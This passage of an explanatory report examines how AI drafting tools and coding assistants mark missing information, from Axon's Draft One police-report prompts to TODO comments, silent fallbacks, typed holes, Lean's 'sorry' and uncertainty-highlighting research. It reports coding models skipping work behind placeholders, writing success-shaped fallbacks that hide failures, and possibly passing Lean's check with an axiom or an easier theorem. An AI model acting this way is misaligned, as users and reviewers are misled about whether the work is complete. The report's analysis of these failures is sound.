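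The accuracy result deserves some caution. If there is no real difference on any of six independent dimensions, the chance that at least one p-value falls below 0.05 is about 26%. The researchers also calculated that six lower ratings out of six would rarely happen by chance (p = 0.031), but that calculation treats the ratings as independent. A supervisor who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several dimensions. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed, which may differ from how well it matched events.

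Despite the lower ratings, supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in both groups. Adams et al. see this as a failure of oversight, because software that works only from a transcript is bound to miss what officers saw, yet supervisors approved its reports as often as the others. The low approval rate complicates that interpretation, since supervisors rejected nearly four-fifths of the reports in each group. But the interpretation does fit a weakness of deletable prompts, because once an officer deletes one, the supervisor receives an ordinary-looking report with no sign that anything is missing.

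The two quality studies provide no good evidence that Draft One makes reports more complete. Axon's study found better wording, while the text analysis by Adams et al. found that AI-assisted reports were more complex and harder to read. The text analysis is stronger evidence because of its random assignment, although 20 AI-assisted reports are a small sample. In comments published by the ACLU, Adams says that no independent evaluation supports what vendors are telling police departments. He also cites a study in which a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident.

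### Is the extra work worth it?

Axon says the prompts deliberately slow officers down so that they read the draft and add what they know, and that the prompts also discourage the model from inventing details. The company compares the process to the report templates that many officers already fill in. This defence is convincing when the missing detail is the method of measuring speed, because the officer can supply it in a few seconds and an invented answer could end up in court.

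The prompts also matter because an officer who answers them from memory adds some of that recollection to the report. Stanley says body-camera footage and an officer's memory are separate sources of evidence, and a report that merely summarises the footage leaves a court with only one. If the officer deletes all the prompts, the report is little more than a summary of the audio.

But Stanley's argument is also a reason not to ask for those memories inside a finished draft. Memory is easily altered, so he wants officers to give their account before they see the video or other evidence. Officer Smith has already read the software's version of the stop when he reaches the prompt about his reasons for a warning.

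According to the May 2026 guide, Draft One can now analyse the transcript and suggest details for the officer to type or dictate before it writes the draft. Officers can ignore the suggestions or skip this step. In the podcast, Adams says tools that question officers could be useful, but he knows of no evaluation of them.

Asking officers for details before drafting makes the report harder to examine later, because Draft One blends their answers into the draft and doesn't store what they typed or dictated. The "first AI draft" that California requires agencies to keep may therefore mix the officer's memories with the transcript, with no way to tell them apart. An [INSERT] prompt at least shows where the officer had to add something. Stanley would prefer that officers record a spoken account, which software would transcribe and tidy up, and that the department keep the recording. Draft One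 can now write a report from narration alone, but it discards the narration. Keeping it would give departments the benefit of early questions and a record of the answers.

Nobody outside Axon can check how its software selects prompts for officers. Stanley reports that an Axon executive said hidden instructions determine when the model prompts officers for more information. If a draft has no prompt for a car's speed, a defence lawyer can't tell whether the model failed to include one or Axon's instructions never called for one. Adams argues that such instructions should be open to inspection because they help produce a legal document.

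EFF and the ACLU oppose AI-written police reports altogether. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept them for now. Better prompts would not resolve all of these objections, particularly those about memory and who wrote what. The choice suggested earlier between "not known" and "does not apply" would still help departments that use the software anyway, if the software saved that choice with the report.

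None of these studies compared Draft One with and without its prompts, so they can't show whether the prompts make reports more complete or just take up officers' time. A department could find out by turning the prompts off for a random half of its reports and checking both halves against the footage. California agencies could start by using the drafts they now have to keep to count how many prompts officers answered and how many they deleted. They could then watch the footage for a sample of the deleted prompts to see whether there had been something to report.

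## How should missing parts of a program be marked?

An officer can delete every [INSERT] prompt from a police report and still hand in something that reads well. Programmers have a stronger option, because a gap in a program can make it stop. Silent guesses are also more dangerous in code, because they can run thousands of times without anyone looking at them, while a police report usually has a reader.

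### One function written four ways

Suppose the consultant's firm asks a coding assistant for a program that writes invoices. One function must return the sales tax rate for a client's state. The rates are on the firm's accounting server, and the firm already has a function called fetch_rate that requests them, but nobody has told the assistant the server's address. The assistant could write a comment and a made-up value:

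```python
def tax_rate(state):
    # TODO: get the rate from the accounting server
    return 0.07
```

Python ignores comments when it runs a program, so this function returns 7% for every state. If the true rate is 8%, a $40,000 invoice comes out $400 short, and 50 such invoices come out $20,000 short. People who see only the invoices can't tell that the rate is a guess, because the comment appears only in the code.

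The assistant could instead raise an exception, an error that stops the program unless other code handles it:

```python
def tax_rate(state):
    raise NotImplementedError("Needs the accounting server's address")
```

This program runs normally until it needs a tax rate, then stops and prints the message with the line number, so it doesn't send an invoice with the wrong tax.

A third version falls back on sample data:

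```python
def tax_rate(state):
    try:
        return fetch_rate("accounting-server", state)
    except Exception:
        return SAMPLE_RATES.get(state, 0.07)
```

The address is invented, so the request fails and the "except" line returns a rate from a made-up list. The invoice looks complete, and the file contains no TODO. This version can do harm even after somebody enters the right address, because the function will return made-up rates without warning whenever the server is down.

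The last version uses a typed hole, a gap whose kind of content the programming language knows. In Hazel, a research language from the University of Michigan, it would look roughly like this:

```
let tax_rate: String -> Float = fun state -> ? in
```

The question mark is the hole, and the first half of the line describes the function, which takes text and returns a decimal number. Hazel can check the rest of the program against that description. When the program runs, Hazel calculates what it can and leaves the hole in the result, so the tax on $40,000 comes out as `40,000 × ?`.

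Programmers call an error loud if it stops the program or alerts somebody, and silent if the program carries on without warning. The exception is loud, but it may come late. If the firm charges tax only to clients in other states, the program could run for months and then stop halfway through a batch of invoices. A test that calls every function, or a search for "NotImplementedError" before release, would find the gap earlier.

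Stopping can also do more harm than a slightly wrong answer. In the earlier comparison, L is very high for a shop that can't take payments because one tax rate is missing. The shop might do better to fall back on yesterday's rate and mark the fallback by recording a warning and labeling the invoice provisional.

### Missing details and skipped code

The version with the exception leaves out more than it needs to. The assistant lacks only the address, so it could finish the function and leave a gap for that alone:

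```python
import os
SERVER = os.environ["ACCOUNTING_SERVER"]

def tax_rate(state):
    return fetch_rate(SERVER, state)
```

This program reads the address from a setting outside the code. If nobody has entered an address, Python stops the program before it writes any invoices and shows the name of the missing setting. The firm can then enter the address without editing the program.

An assistant can also leave a placeholder for code it has enough information to write. If it writes "TODO: add up the invoice lines", it has skipped work it could have done in seconds, and the user may need an hour to do it. A comment such as "rest of the code remains the same", by contrast, stands for code that already exists. It saves space in a chat, but if a tool saves the model's output as the new file, the comment replaces that code.

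Users complained about skipped code in late 2023, soon after OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo. Griffin (2023) reported in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* that the chatbot might write a little of a program and tell the user to fill in the rest. The Daily Dot quoted a post by a developer who wanted a version of the game Pong and said ChatGPT kept adding "placeholders and todos, even if I tell it not to". He would have preferred a program that broke off partway, so that he could press "continue". Digital Trends reported that several users confirmed the problem with their own examples.

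TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* describes a similar case outside programming. ChatGPT was supposed to extract a list of products, but offered a file with a single entry as a template for the user to complete. The article also quotes OpenAI's reply of 8 December, which said that the company had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change "certainly isn't intentional".

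OpenAI released an updated preview on 25 January 2024 (*New embedding models and API updates*, 2024). The company said the update was meant to reduce "laziness", according to CIO Dive. Soon afterwards, a post on the Cursor coding tool's user forum cited test results that suggested the opposite.

Those results came from Aider, an open-source tool that lets a model edit files. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the test, which has 89 tasks from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model must move a long function out of the class (a group of related functions) that contains it. The model has all the code it needs, so any code missing from its answer is work it skipped.

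Aider detects skipped code by counting the elements in the function's syntax tree, which breaks code into its grammatical parts. The moved function must have about as many elements as the original, and the class it came from must shrink by about the same number. This check catches skipped code regardless of how the comment left in its place is worded.

In Aider's tests, GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when it gave its edits as blocks of text to find and replace, and 61% when it used unified diffs, a standard format that marks each added or removed line. The number of tasks with "lazy comments", which stand in for code the model left out, fell from 12 to 4. Aider suggests that the model writes more rigorously when its output is meant for a program to read. But the model passed about 36 more tasks with the new format, and lazy comments disappeared from only eight, so most of the improvement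 must have come from something else, such as edits that applied correctly. Popular tricks like promising the model a $2,000 tip lowered the scores.

### What happens when a tool bans placeholders?

Several published instructions for coding tools forbid placeholders. A prompt on PromptHub tells the model to always give the full contents of a file and never write "rest of the code remains the same". This rule makes sense for a tool that overwrites files, and it still lets the model mark a detail it doesn't have.

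Judis, a web developer, reproduces a broader ban in a prompt for a tool that saves the model's output directly to a file. The prompt demands complete, functional code with "NO PLACEHOLDERS", repeats "DO NOT OMIT ANYTHING FOR BREVITY" five times, and forbids comments. If an assistant under these rules doesn't know the accounting server's address, it can't leave a TODO, and code that raises an exception would hardly count as fully functional. An invented address, with sample rates as a fallback, would appear to satisfy every instruction until somebody checked the invoices.

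The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* bans "silent defaults" and "success-shaped fallbacks", which are values that make a failed step look as if it had worked. But it also tells the coding agent to deliver working code and to "make reasonable assumptions" when details are missing, and an agent could treat a 7% tax rate as a reasonable assumption. The agent may instead finish by stating explicitly what is blocking it and asking a specific question. It must also label every item on its plan as done, blocked or cancelled, so a leftover TODO stays visible.

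OpenAI's newer guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, suggests that developers ask the model to make reversible assumptions and state them. A guessed tax rate is reversible only until the first invoice goes out. The guide also describes a tool that lets the model ask the user a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. With that tool, the assistant could ask for the server address and write the rest of the invoice program while it waits.

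Zed's *Leaked Prompts*, in which the maker of a code editor publishes its own instructions, is stricter about guessing. Zed's agent must not make up an answer, must label its inferences, and should ask when the project doesn't contain the information it needs. It must also tell the user if a service requires a password or key. Zed bans placeholders in the commands the agent sends to its tools, but the same sentence also bans invented file paths. These commands run immediately, leaving no time to fill a gap or correct a guess, so the agent has to find the real value first.

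Programmers' accounts from the past two years suggest why some of these rules exist. *After months with Claude Code, the biggest time sink isn't bugs* describes a program whose login to an outside service failed from the start. Its error handling returned sample data instead, and nobody noticed for three days. The account recommends keeping fallbacks but displaying a banner or recording a message whenever one is in use. In *Beware LLMs' pathological guardrailing*, one programmer instructs coding agents to "fail early and visibly" and never to produce invalid defaults after an error.

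These accounts show that agents sometimes write silent fallbacks, but not how often, or whether bans on placeholders make them more common. A tool's developer could test this by removing one necessary detail from each of a few hundred tasks and giving them to the agent with and without the ban. The developer would then count how many programs stop at the missing part, how many contain a TODO with an invented value, and how many return sample data.

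Silent failures can also mislead the agents themselves. *SilentProbe* (Vaughan, 2026) studies online services that agents use as tools. Some services respond to a faulty request with an empty list instead of an error message. In 41% of cases, agents that received such a list told the user that nothing existed. The study concerns services rather than AI-written code, but an agent that writes a silent fallback creates the same problem for any program or agent that later uses the code's output.

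### Holes that software can check

The software that runs a program ignores TODO comments. Hazel's typed holes are part of the language, so Hazel always tracks where they are and what kind of value belongs in each. It also puts a hole around any code that doesn't fit its surroundings, which lets the programmer run and test the rest.

*Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes* (Blinn, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this information to help a language model fill the gaps. In its example, a programmer is building an app for painting with emojis and has left a hole in the function that responds to a user's clicks. The function takes a "Model" and an "Action", but other files define both terms. A language model that sees only the code near the hole tends to invent plausible definitions. Hazel looks up the two definitions, then any further definitions they depend on, and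 adds them to the prompt along with useful existing functions. If the generated code contains errors, Hazel sends the error messages back and the language model tries again.

Blinn and colleagues report that the definitions were particularly helpful. The software can use the hole to work out what to search for, much as an assistant who sees [agreed budget] could check the shared folder. This method works for details that are somewhere in the firm's code, but it can't recover an address that nobody wrote down.

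A value can also have the right type and still be wrong. The hole in the tax function needs a decimal number, and 0.07 fits as well as the correct rate. The firm could define a stricter "tax rate" type whose values only fetch_rate can create. A plain 0.07 would then fail the type check, and an assistant could guess a rate only by tampering with fetch_rate.

Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, has a similar marker called "sorry". A mathematician can state a theorem, write "sorry" in place of its proof and use the theorem in later work. Lean accepts this but warns, at the point where "sorry" appears, that the proof is incomplete. Later theorems that depend on it get no warning, so they may look finished. The command "#print axioms" lists everything a theorem relies on without proof, including any "sorry" in the earlier theorems it uses.

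It is much harder to hide a guess in a Lean proof than in an invoice program, because Lean rejects wrong proofs. An assistant could still get past the check by declaring the missing step as an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof. Like the fallback to sample data, this removes the warning without supplying what was missing, but Lean's `#print axioms` command reveals it. No command can tell whether the theorem is the one the user wanted, so an assistant that quietly proves an easier statement will pass.

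### Training a model to leave holes

In the programs so far, somebody has to decide where the holes go. In *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021) trained a model called Grammformer to make that decision as it suggested the next line of a program. In one example, a programmer has just written `target = sys.argv[1]`, which stores the first piece of text the user typed when starting the program. The next line was `ID = sys.argv[2]`. A model can predict that the program will read a second piece of text, but not what the programmer will call it.

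Most models write code from left to right, so they have to produce a variable name before they reach the part of the line they can predict. One such model suggested an unrelated change to the variable `target`. Grammformer suggested `■ = sys.argv[2]`, where the square marks the missing name.

Grammformer avoids the problem by building a syntax tree instead of writing from left to right. It starts with a single empty part, such as "expression". One component then selects the next empty part to expand, or ends the process, and another writes the expansion. For instance, it might expand `r = [expression]` into `r = [expression] * ([expression])`, and eventually into `r = x * ([expression] - foo(args))`. If it stops there, the remaining empty part becomes a hole, so each hole stands for a complete grammatical unit. Simpler models sometimes left a hole that covered an opening bracket but not the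 closing one.

Guo and colleagues had no large collection of code with holes to train on, so they rewarded the model for good suggestions. They created a score called RegexAcc:

RegexAcc = match × (symbols in the suggestion, not counting holes) / (symbols in the real line)

"Match" is 1 if the holes in the suggestion can be filled to produce the real line, and 0 otherwise. The real line in the example has eight symbols.

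| Suggestion | Could it become ID = sys.argv[2]? | RegexAcc |
|---|---|---|
| ID = sys.argv[2] | Yes | 8/8 = 1 |
| ■ = sys.argv[2] | Yes | 7/8 = 0.875 |
| name = sys.argv[2] | No | 0 |
| ■ | Yes | 0/8 = 0 |

The score penalises both wrong guesses and needless holes. If the model is sure of everything except the name, writing a name scores p on average, where p is its chance of being right, so leaving a hole is better unless p is above 87.5%. If a hole would replace half the line, the threshold falls to 50%. The threshold depends on how much code the hole replaces, not on the harm a wrong guess would do. A server address and a variable name count the same if each is one symbol, even though a wrong address could send the firm's data to a stranger.

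RegexAcc is zero for nearly all of a model's early attempts, so the model has little to learn from. Guo and colleagues therefore averaged RegexAcc with ROUGE, which measures overlap and gives partial credit for near misses. They also tried each measure alone on the programming language C#.

| Reward | Average RegexAcc | Average length in symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE only | 0.42 | 8.1 |
| Both | 0.47 | 7.5 |
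| RegexAcc only | 0.51 | 5.8 |

Rewarding overlap alone produced the longest suggestions and the lowest accuracy. This is direct evidence, though only for single lines of code, that a model fills more gaps when it is rewarded for text that looks roughly right.

An ordinary left-to-right model also scored 0.42 on C#, and in Python the scores were 0.21 for Grammformer and 0.17 for the ordinary model. Another model, which could stop when it was unsure but couldn't continue after a hole, scored 0.45 on C# with suggestions averaging only 5.3 symbols. Grammformer sometimes left holes where other models wrote a complete line. The test used more than 300,000 lines in each language, but the models were tiny by today's standards. No programmers used the suggestions, and Guo and colleagues say studies with people are needed to find the right balance between correctness and completeness.

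### Which highlights help programmers?

A tool can also keep the model's code and highlight what the programmer may need to change. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, tested two ways of choosing what to highlight. Thirty employees of a large technology company each corrected errors in three short Python programs written by OpenAI's Codex model. Each participant saw one program without highlights, one with highlights on the words and symbols that Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on those that programmers were likely to edit.

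Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted the edits by having nine other programmers correct the same code, with six working on each program. The researchers highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The two methods highlighted almost the same amount of text, 205 characters for low probability and 203 for likely edits. Participants had ten minutes for each program.

| Average | No highlights | Low probability | Likely edits |
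|---|---|---|---|
| Time (minutes) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests that the corrected code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Participants worked significantly faster with the likely edits highlighted than with the low-probability code highlighted. Highlighting likely edits also led them to add significantly less code than they did with no highlights, but the time saved was only marginally significant (p = 0.066). The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. The time limit probably hid part of the effect, since 70% of participants ran out of time in each of the other two conditions, compared with 44% when likely edits were highlighted.

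Low-probability highlights failed because a model can give correct code a low probability. A new variable could have dozens of suitable names, for example, so each has a low probability. These highlights fell on correct words such as "class" and "return", and missed obvious errors in a program that mixed Python with the rules of another language. One participant called them noise and ignored them. Programmers kept 74% of the low-probability code when it was highlighted and 77% when it wasn't. When highlights instead marked code that was likely to be edited, programmers kept 35% of it, compared with 54% without highlights.

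A highlight in the right place can still mislead. One program converted numbers to base 7 and added an unwanted zero to the end of every result. Participants who deleted the highlighted zero passed all the tests, but their code failed on an unusual input that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine who saw this highlight made that mistake, compared with two of the eleven who saw none. These numbers are too small to show that the highlight caused the mistake. Participants also complained that they couldn't tell from a highlight whether to delete, change or add something. An error message such as "Needs the accounting server's address" makes this clear.

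The study was about wrong code rather than missing code, so it applies to gaps only by analogy. It also tested the highlighting of likely edits under ideal conditions, because the highlights came from people who had already corrected the same programs. A real tool would have to predict edits to code that nobody has seen.

Johnson, Tarlow and Walder (2023), in *R-U-SURE?*, make that prediction by having a model write 31 versions of the next piece of code and treating each as something the programmer might want. Their system suggests the most probable version, then looks for the set of "sure" and "unsure" marks that would be most useful on average across all 31.

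In their simplest scoring rule, a piece of code marked sure earns 1 point if the programmer keeps it and loses 1 if the programmer deletes it. With an unsure mark, it could earn 0.7 or lose 0.3, because the programmer has to check it but is less likely to be caught out. If p is the chance that the programmer keeps the code, the averages are

sure: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

unsure: 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p) = p − 0.3

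The unsure mark is better when p is below 0.7, so a word must appear in at least 22 of the 31 versions to go unmarked. Below 0.3, even the unsure mark loses points, and it is better to leave the word out. The full system uses a more complex rule that groups neighbouring changes together. It can also mark a spot between two words where code is probably missing.

Comparing whole versions catches errors that word-by-word probabilities can miss. If a model makes an unlikely choice early on, the words that follow from it may all have high probability, but R-U-SURE can detect that most versions made a different choice. Johnson and colleagues tested the marks on 45,000 examples in four programming languages, comparing them with the changes needed to reach the real code. They used F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if a method finds most of the changes and raises few false alarms. R-U-SURE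 scored 72, and marks based on each word's probability scored between 61 and 64.

R-U-SURE's advantage was much smaller on the usefulness score it was designed to maximise. It scored 84.4 points more than a suggestion with no unsure marks, while marking as much code as possible scored 81.8 more. A tool could therefore mark nearly everything and score almost as well, although programmers would probably soon ignore the marks. Johnson and colleagues tested the system on stored code, not with programmers. It took between a second and a minute to run, which is slow for suggestions that appear as somebody types. However, they report that a faster model trained to copy its marks was about as accurate.

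As with repeated answers in prose, R-U-SURE can't detect a guess that the model makes every time. It will mark the server address in the invoice program as unsure if the 31 versions contain many different addresses, but not if they all contain "localhost", the usual name for the programmer's own computer. The program will probably still fail with a visible error when it finds no accounting server there, unless the assistant has also added a fallback to sample rates.
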